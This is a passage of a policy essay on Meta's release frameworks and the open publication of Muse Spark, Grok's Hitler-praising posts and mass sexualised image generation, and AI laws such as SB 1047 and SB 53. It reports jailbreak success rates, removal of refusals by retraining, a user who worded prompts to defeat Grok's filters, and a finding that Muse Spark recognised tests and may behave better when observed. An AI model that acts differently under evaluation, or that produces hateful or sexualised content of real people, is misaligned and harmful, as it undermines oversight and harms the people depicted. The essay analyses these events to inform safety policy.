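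### Meta's rules for dangerous models

Meta issued its first release rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. On 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's launch, it replaced them with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. By October it was using a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

The April version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or large financial losses, and loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. For each danger, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work. It then rates a model by how much the model could contribute to those scenarios before safeguards are added.

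| Rating | 2025 rule | April 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with safeguards |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The new rules for "high" models are loosened less than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version also allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The change for "critical" models matters more, since Meta no longer promises to stop. Meta also made the top two ratings easier to reach, by replacing a standard that mainly asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario with one that asks whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta called the new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the ratings and the tests, but not the rules for what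 happens after a bad result.

The April framework allows Meta to publish weights, but it requires harder tests first. For a hosted model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it prompts, while for an open model it also considers attackers who can train the model further. Meta promises to further train any candidate for open release in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI ran this kind of worst-case test on gpt-oss. Meta also promises to update a model's safety report promptly if it moves the model from hosted to open.

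The framework partly avoids a weakness of marginal-risk arguments, which is that the baseline shifts as competitors release more dangerous models. Meta includes a catastrophe only if people could not already cause it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", so it can't use a competitor's dangerous model to justify its own. But Meta is inconsistent, because it defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". The same model could therefore look dangerous by one standard and harmless by the other.

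### The closed launch

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April inside its own products. Fortune (2026) described it as primarily an in-house tool "at least for the moment", unlike Meta's earlier models, which anyone could download.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* followed on 28 April. Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably posed a "high" risk before safeguards, and that the risk was "moderate or lower" afterwards. It also rated the other two dangers "moderate or lower", mainly because the model wasn't capable enough at hacking or working on its own.

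Some of the tests covered the steps at which people trying to build a weapon tend to get stuck. Meta ran them on Muse Spark and three open models that it did not name. One of the three, Model A, did about as well as Muse Spark:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
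| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Publishing Muse Spark in April might therefore have added little biological risk, though perhaps more chemical risk. A company that considered only marginal risk could have used these scores to argue for immediate release. Meta kept the model closed, which is consistent with its stricter baseline.

In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited safety checks as the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, but they were probably not the only reason. Before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta would keep its next models closed at first, to manage safety risks and to protect their specifications. Meta had apparently planned a closed launch before it published any bad result.

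### Safeguards that stayed on Meta's servers

Meta lists three kinds of safeguard that reduced the chemical and biological risk: refusals on dangerous topics, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for possible attackers. Refusals can come from the model's training or from filters around it. Only the trained refusals would come with a downloaded model, and people can remove them.

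The "moderate or lower" rating therefore applied to Muse Spark as part of a service. Meta wrote that it had assessed the model's "deployment within Meta AI", the company's assistant.

The refusal scores have the same limitation. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests on BioTIER, a test of requests for information that could support biological weapons, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta ran this test on the complete service, so the score doesn't show how often the model would refuse if someone ran its weights outside that service.

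Other results give a rough idea of how well the model resists attacks by itself. Jailbreaks requesting help with hacking succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against the full service, so most of the resistance on that test came from the model. The model did worse on a broader test in which an AI attacker adapted its approach over several messages. Those attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

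These attackers used only prompts. In June, Meta released a version that reasons for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the assessment left out malicious fine-tuning because users did not have access to the underlying model. That was sensible for a hosted model, but it means the results can't show that the weights would be safe to publish.

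Monitoring also affects how much protection a given refusal rate provides. Meta's standards for a model above the "moderate" level include, for example, at least 80% safe responses on BioTIER and at least 40% when attackers use typical jailbreaks. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within three tries about 94% of the time. This probably overstates the danger, because real attempts aren't independent and a model may refuse some requests every time. But Meta can notice repeated attempts on its own service and close the account, whereas someone with a private copy can keep trying. Meta says it may set a higher standard for deployments that increase the risk.

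### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Meta widened access gradually. With version 1.1, it let outside developers use Muse Spark through an API and connect it to other software, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, trained on Muse Spark's outputs.

The same day, Meta announced that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described that version as then Meta's most advanced model on the market. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish those weights too. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it intends to keep closed.

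Muse Spark Open, the downloadable form of version 1.2, appeared on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at any one time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it together. It was by then an older version, but it may not be far behind its successor, because PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) states that it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. (A base model is what a developer has before the later training that shapes its behaviour.)

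The two open models have different licences. Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model (Hugging Face, 2026). Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, which sets "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free. These limits won't deter criminals, though they matter to companies that want to build a business on the model.

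Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it. Meta's engineers wrote in the PyTorch announcement that this was to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta thus recognised that the protections on its servers would not come with the download.

That helps against people who only send prompts, but it is less likely to stop people who retrain the model. Meta's retraining software, TorchTitan, supported Muse Spark Open from the first day. Companies need such software to adapt the model to their work, which is one of the main benefits of open weights, but an attacker can use it to remove refusals. Retraining a model this large takes far more hardware than running it, so most individuals would have to rely on a copy that a better-equipped team had modified.

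### How the open version could have passed

Meta announced that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement doesn't give the model's risk rating or any results for a retrained version. It refers readers to a model card for details. On release day, Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

The April framework makes the result hard to explain. Under that framework, a minor variant of a model inherits the original's rating and needs "at least equivalent mitigations". A larger change requires a new assessment, with attackers who can retrain the model taken into account. No downloadable model can have an equivalent of Meta's monitoring, so Meta must have had some other basis for its decision. There are four main possibilities:

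- **The model knows less.** Meta could have removed dangerous biology from the training data, which would be the most durable solution. But the announcement credits additional safety training and doesn't mention filtering.
- **The safety training resists removal.** This would be a major scientific advance, since none of the open models that Hossain and colleagues tested kept its refusals.
- **Retraining is too difficult for the attackers Meta has in mind.** The April framework lets Meta consider the cost of misuse and the need for computing power, materials and laboratories. This is a reasonable argument about someone working alone, but it fails if that person can download a copy that others have already modified.
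- **The new framework has a different standard.** Meta might now compare a model with other open models. The April test scores would give that argument some support, but it would bring back the moving baseline.

The most useful evidence would be biology scores for a version of the model that Meta had deliberately trained to be dangerous, compared with scores for the best open models available at the time. OpenAI published this kind of evidence for gpt-oss. If Meta's model card or full report contains such scores and they are low, the case for the release is strong. High refusal rates for the unmodified model would be much weaker evidence.

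The cybersecurity rating also needs new evidence. In April, Meta considered the risk moderate partly because Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in a test called CyBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Meta built Muse Spark Open, the October model, for programming and long tasks that it carries out on its own. Those skills overlap with hacking, so the April result is not a reliable measure of how well the newer model can hack.

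A delay in publishing the full report matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because Meta can't recall the weights if outside experts find a mistake in the report.

Outside organisations tested the original hosted model. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model may therefore behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. In a separate test of 5,874 scenarios where a model under pressure could choose a dangerous tool, Muse Spark was less likely to do so than other leading models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*.

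These results are somewhat reassuring about the hosted model's behaviour, but they don't show what an attacker could do with a retrained copy. Now that the weights are public, independent researchers can test this without Meta's permission.

### Who approves a release

Under the April framework, the chief AI officer oversees testing and safeguards, helps assign the risk rating, and approves deployment. The director of alignment and risk carries out much of this work and reports any problems to the chief AI officer. As chief AI officer, Wang therefore had the final say on the safety of models from the lab he leads. The board's role was to oversee the company's compliance in general.

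eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported an August plan to give Meta's independent directors authority over release criteria. The plan is an improvement, because an executive who wants to launch a model would no longer also decide what counts as safe enough. But the directors will still depend on Meta's staff for test results, and Zuckerberg controls the company they are supposed to check.

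Muse Spark Open was an early opportunity to use the new arrangement, but Meta's announcement doesn't mention the board, which leaves open whether the directors approved the criteria for this release or saw the results beforehand. The board could strengthen its role by requiring Meta to publish worst-case test results before the weights.

### Why Meta changed course

Meta found a serious risk, withheld the weights for six months, and added safety training before it released a later version. Its supporters can argue that it followed the evidence. Zuckerberg had promised to open only "some" models, so withholding this one did not break his word. But Meta had already planned to launch the model closed. The test result gave it a good reason to continue with that plan, but doesn't show that Meta would have withheld a model it had intended to publish.

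Critics can argue instead that Meta adjusted its standards to allow the release. The April framework is weak evidence for this, because Meta used it to launch a hosted model and made a "high" rating easier to reach. The events after June are more suspicious, because Meta replaced its framework again and announced its plan to publish the weights two months before announcing that the model had passed. That public promise gave Meta a strong incentive to find the model safe. But the additional training suggests that Meta did more than change the rules, and only tests of a retrained version could show whether that was enough.

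Competition probably influenced the timing most. Chinese open models were improving quickly, and Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its development to remain centred in the United States. This explains why Meta wanted a strong American open model in 2026, but a commercial motive doesn't make the release unsafe.

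Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed shows the limits of its commitment to openness more clearly. Wang says that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can defend keeping Wonder closed as a precaution, but OpenAI and Anthropic can say the same of their own closed models.

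## What followed when Grok ran with fewer filters

xAI can tighten or loosen Grok's restraints at any time, which Meta cannot do with Muse Spark Open. The public twice saw how Grok behaved with few restraints. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, and the following winter it edited photographs of real people to undress them. The July posts are relevant to Musk's claim that a model with less political training is more truthful. The images raise the question of what to do about harmful requests if blocking them counts as censorship.

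### The posts of July 2025

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt that weekend. The new version included instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

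On 8 July, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI switched the account off that afternoon, but people could still use the chatbot privately. Four days later, xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior", as Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* gives the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind the Grok account. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. The language model itself had not changed. xAI experimented with the instructions to find out which ones had caused the posts, and blamed three:

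- tell it like it is, and don't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct;
- understand the tone and context of a post, and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human, and keep it engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The company deleted the old instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had triggered this behavior, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

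If this account is right, the episode is weaker evidence against Musk than it first appears. Only one of the three lines concerns political correctness. The other two were instructions to match the bot's audience, and a bot that copies the tone of extremists may write extremist replies regardless of its political slant. xAI's statement doesn't separate the effects of the three lines.

But the old instructions also called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology) and told it to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality. These instructions did not keep it truthful. Musk argues that training a model to be politically correct teaches it to lie, but removing that pressure leaves others in place, such as the pressure on Grok in July to please its users, some of whom admired Hitler.

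xAI says it tests Grok's prompts before release, but the faulty update reached the bot by another route. A filter that checked finished replies for praise of Hitler would have worked whatever the cause, including an update that nobody had foreseen. It might occasionally have blocked a historian's quotation, but that would have been a minor drawback on a public account.

The episode also showed that people could read Grok's published system prompt without learning everything Grok had been told. Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, which fits xAI's explanation that old code had supplied the line. After the posts, xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt. The Decoder found that the prompt for Grok 4, launched on 9 July, still allowed such claims if they were well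 supported. That condition is defensible, because a true statement can offend people.

### The images of winter 2025–26

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editor into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph by asking the bot. People used it to put real women into tiny bikinis and sexual poses. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote a person who worked on the image generator and had often seen requests to undress someone since spring 2025. That person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Two other people said X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children.

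The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's AI-assisted count found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts this to 190 sexualised images a minute, and one of a child every 41 seconds.

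The sample contained only 101 such images, so by chance alone the true number of sexualised images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The classification is a larger source of uncertainty, because it depends on judging from a picture how old someone is and whether the image is sexual. A sexualised image is also not necessarily illegal.

Two other counts suggest that CCDH's figures are the right order of magnitude. The New York Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people wearing very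 little. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not all of those images were necessarily sexual.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, since an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

The company responded in three steps:

| Date in January 2026 | What the company did | What people could still do |
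|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Warned users that they could face suspension and legal consequences | Undress people with Grok as before |
| 9 January | Limited image editing on X to paying users | Pay for the feature, or use Grok's website free |
| 14 January | Stopped Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and announced blocks by location where such images are illegal | Make the images in the separate Grok app, at least in the United States |

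Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) covered the first step and reported that X did not apologize for what Grok could do. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) A Futurism timeline describes the gaps left by the second step. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) and DW reported the third step, which applied to paying users too. The Washington Post then found that the Grok app would still make the images for Americans.

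Governments had begun to act before the third step. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked X, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. Musk called the British government "fascist" and said that ministers "want any excuse for censorship", according to Fortune (2026). xAI replied to Fortune's request for comment with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies".

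Two days later, the company introduced much of what its critics had asked for. The speed of the change suggests that blocking had been technically possible all along. So does the fact that the largest AI companies had usually put strict limits on altering pictures of real people.

### Punishing users instead of blocking requests

While Musk accused ministers of censorship, he warned users that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* quotes X's safety account using almost the same words. Together, the statements imply that people should be free to make their requests and that those who break the law should be punished afterwards.

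English and American law has long treated prior restraint, which stops speech before publication, with more suspicion than penalties imposed afterwards. An official who blocks material in advance can suppress lawful speech without the public learning what it missed, whereas a prosecutor has to prove an offence in court. If a filter is a kind of prior restraint, people who value free speech have reason to prefer account suspensions and lawsuits over filters.

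The comparison with uploading leaves out who makes the picture. Someone who uploads an illegal image already has it, but with Grok the company's own model creates the image, so a refusal takes nothing away from the user. The warning also covers only illegal content. Where the law allows people to edit a stranger's photograph to show her in a bikini, the warning doesn't protect her.

xAI has acted on the warning. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user over explicit material. The complaint opens with a screenshot of Musk's January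 warning, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. In August, gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026) reported a similar suit against an Arkansas photographer, whom xAI accuses of using pictures of his young clients.

xAI's defence is that it had safeguards and that the South Carolina man worded his prompts to defeat them, as The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* explains. If so, the case shows why a company needs penalties as well as filters, since some people will get past any filter. xAI also says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US centre that collects evidence of child exploitation, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). That is a substantial amount of enforcement.

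Penalties alone work badly when a tool produces harm in bulk. A penalty *F* deters someone who expects to gain *G* only if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the probability of being caught and punished. An editor that takes seconds to use can produce far more offences than the police can investigate, which pushes *q* towards zero. Suppose each of CCDH's estimated 23,000 images of children took an investigator one hour. Keeping up with images arriving at that rate would take more than 400 full-time investigators, without counting a single image of an adult.

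Newly generated images are also harder to detect. Platforms usually catch child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images. An image Grok has just made isn't in the database, so matching doesn't flag it.

Some harms also can't be undone. A court can fine the person who made an image, but it can't retrieve every copy or make classmates and colleagues forget it. OECD's *Grok AI Used to Generate Explicit Images of Minor* (2026) summarises a Wyoming woman's allegation that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 explicit images from one childhood photograph. If her account is true, a filter that blocked the early requests could have prevented nearly all of those images.

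She has joined a class action against xAI. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the new plaintiffs also accuse the company of giving the authorities too little information about an alleged perpetrator. The allegation is especially damaging because xAI relies on punishment, and the police need that information to punish anyone.

Punishing people afterwards works better than filtering when context decides whether something is harmful and the damage can be repaired. For example, a filter can't easily tell defamation from satire, and a court can order a correction or compensation. But few people have a legitimate reason to undress a stranger's photograph, so blocking those requests prevents little legitimate use. The case for acting beforehand is even stronger with weapons, because punishment can't undo deaths and an attacker may not expect to survive. xAI accepts this in biology, where its written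 framework provides for filters.

### The safety team and the Kim lawsuit

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Washington Post's sources. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. A small group of senior leaders at xAI shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month the image editor arrived on X. Safety staff at X had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI.

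Siddiqui and colleagues also describe a commercial motive for loosening the limits on sexual content. Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure of how long people spent talking to it, called "user active seconds". xAI had once told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the model would not learn to produce it, but that rule had changed by the summer of 2025. Between 1 and 19 January, as the scandal grew, average daily downloads of the app were 72% higher than in the same part of December.

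A dislike of censorship may therefore explain only part of what happened. A company with no view on free speech could have made the same choices to attract users, and sharing Musk's view would not have prevented a company from hiring more safety staff. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building systems to detect abuse and threats to children.

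Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, sued in California in June 2026. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), puts most of the blame on Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him. It alleges that Musk expected the company to obey the law and carry out proper safety testing, and that Ba failed to follow Musk's directives. Ba allegedly said that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway".

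The complaint alleges, for example, that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid safety tests that EU law required, and that Musk had to intervene. Kim also says he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and more training to refuse dangerous questions. He briefed Musk on a safety project on 12 September, and Ba fired him three days later. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected. Kim asked Musk for his job back that night but got no answer. Most of the safety team later left.

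These are one side's claims. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* noted that no court had tested them and that xAI and SpaceX had not immediately responded. Kim's lawyers also have a reason to present Musk as a supporter of safety. If he was, Kim's warnings would have exposed Ba for disobeying Musk, which gives Ba a motive.

Even so, the complaint doesn't clear Musk. It says his stated goal was for xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and it attributes the July posts to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias. xAI said that old code had been added by accident, though both accounts attribute the posts to instructions. Musk also left Ba in a senior position. Nolan (2026) writes in *X-odus* that Ba led research and safety until he left in February 2026, about five months after Kim was fired.

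Kim's account seems to contradict the former employees who told The Verge that Musk had deliberately loosened Grok's restraints. Both accounts could be true if Musk wanted tests for catastrophic risks and compliance with the law but few limits on offensive or sexual content, a distinction similar to one in xAI's documents. In that case, a staff shortage and an uncooperative manager could have weakened even the safeguards that Musk supported.

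### The lawsuits and the European response

The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, filed suits on 23 November 2026. They argue that Musk's companies disregarded safety while building and launching Grok, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) also reports an allegation that the company designed one of Grok's settings to produce nudity.

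Both states also accuse the companies of deceiving customers. Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe. Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* refers to "false reassurances" that users' data and images would be safe. Misleading people would also violate Musk's own principle, and calling the suits censorship doesn't answer these claims, because they concern what a company told people about its product.

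New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December, as Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of its residents, both adults and children, and that the companies ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) adds that the state wants civil penalties of $5,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 50 images, the total would be $250,000, a small sum for a company of SpaceX's size. The state also wants the defendants to give up profits and to be permanently banned from practices it considers deceptive or unfair, which could matter more than the penalties. The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that eight other states had also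 taken legal action against AI platforms over child safety.

xAI's best defence is probably the one Musk gave in January. He said that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, that its "operating principle" is to obey the laws of each country or state, and that the company fixes the fault immediately when "adversarial hacking" produces something unexpected. That could explain isolated cases like the one in South Carolina. It is a poor explanation for an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, many of which people got simply by asking. The principle also undercuts his complaint about Britain. If Grok obeys local law, British law decides what it may do there, even if Musk considers that law censorship.

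The European Commission opened an inquiry in late January into whether putting Grok into X had broken EU law. It said that the risks from illegal content, including manipulated sexual images, "seem to have materialised". The EU has also banned nudification tools, which undress people in photographs. Unlike Musk's warning, the ban applies before anyone has become a victim. An app that does nothing else would have to close to comply, but Grok can edit all kinds of pictures, so xAI could comply with a filter that blocks requests to undress people.

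## Which legal duties each camp accepted and which it fought

A company that can already filter images can easily comply with a ban on nudification tools. Since 2023 lawmakers have proposed much heavier duties, and several of the same laws have applied to Meta, Mistral and xAI. Andreessen's firm has also campaigned on some of them. Comparing their responses helps distinguish duties that conflict with a principle from duties a company merely dislikes.

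### The EU's exemption for open models

Mistral spent much of 2023 trying to keep binding duties on general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, argued its case in public. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators agreed in December to keep the duties but lighten them for most open models.

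The Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from only the first two duties.

A licence that limits commercial use doesn't qualify. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should therefore pass, while Muse Spark Open's "limited commercial terms" probably fail. The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

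operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters active at one time and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, would cross the line after about 40 trillion tokens. Because inactive parameters don't count, a developer can publish a very large model and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk.

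The exemption from documentation duties is reasonable because outsiders can learn a lot about a published model by examining it. But publication doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so the Act doesn't exempt open developers from the duties for systemic risk.

### Three answers to the Code of Practice

The July 2025 Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to makers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists its subjects as risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting.

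A company that signs this chapter must write a framework stating how much risk it will accept. It must test its models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also send its findings to the EU's AI Office, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must protect its models' weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them, but it can meet all of these duties and still release open weights.

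Meta nevertheless refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Neither complaint is specific to open weights.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. This fits Musk's fear of dangerous AI. It also shows that Meta could have rejected the copyright chapter and accepted the one on safety.

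Mistral signed all three chapters. Shortly before, it and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The request fits poorly with Mensch's argument for regulating applications, because delaying the whole Act would also delay its rules on uses such as screening job applicants. Signing the safety chapter required little of Mistral for Large 3, because the company doesn't classify that model as a systemic risk.

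Companies that refuse the Code must still obey the Act, but they have to demonstrate compliance some other way. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, apply from 2 August 2026. A recall order could make Meta take down an open model, but it wouldn't remove copies on private machines.

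### SB 1047 and the duty to shut a model down

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to conflicting with open weights. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers had to be able to fully shut down such a model. They also had to guard against "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. The state could sue developers that didn't guard against these harms.

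Meta opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm, campaigned against it and warned that it would hurt startups as well as open-source developers.

Wiener answered several of these objections with amendments. The amended shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights could comply by switching off its own machines. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the new version. Developers would also have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

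The amendments dealt with shutdown but only partly with liability. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against the change attackers are most likely to make. Reasonable care doesn't require preventing every misuse, however. Lawyers often explain the idea with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless to skip a precaution when

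*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a worst-case test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by two percentage points. The test prevents $10 million of expected damage, twice its cost, so a careful developer would run it. OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss in 2025 and then published the weights.

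The amended bill was therefore compatible with openness, though it made careless publication riskier. Developers could still fairly object that nobody knew how courts would define reasonable care, given that no known method makes a model's refusals permanent.

Musk said in August 2024 that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. His support is more credible because his company would have had to comply, although a company that hosts its main models can easily shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. His objection is close to Mensch's case for regulating applications.

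### SB 53 and the turn to disclosure

After the veto, lawmakers in several states moved from liability towards transparency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, all of which would require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also requires companies to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or make them liable for what others do with it.

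Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the bill's provisions for startups but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI. xAI chose to comply, as its December 2025 framework shows.

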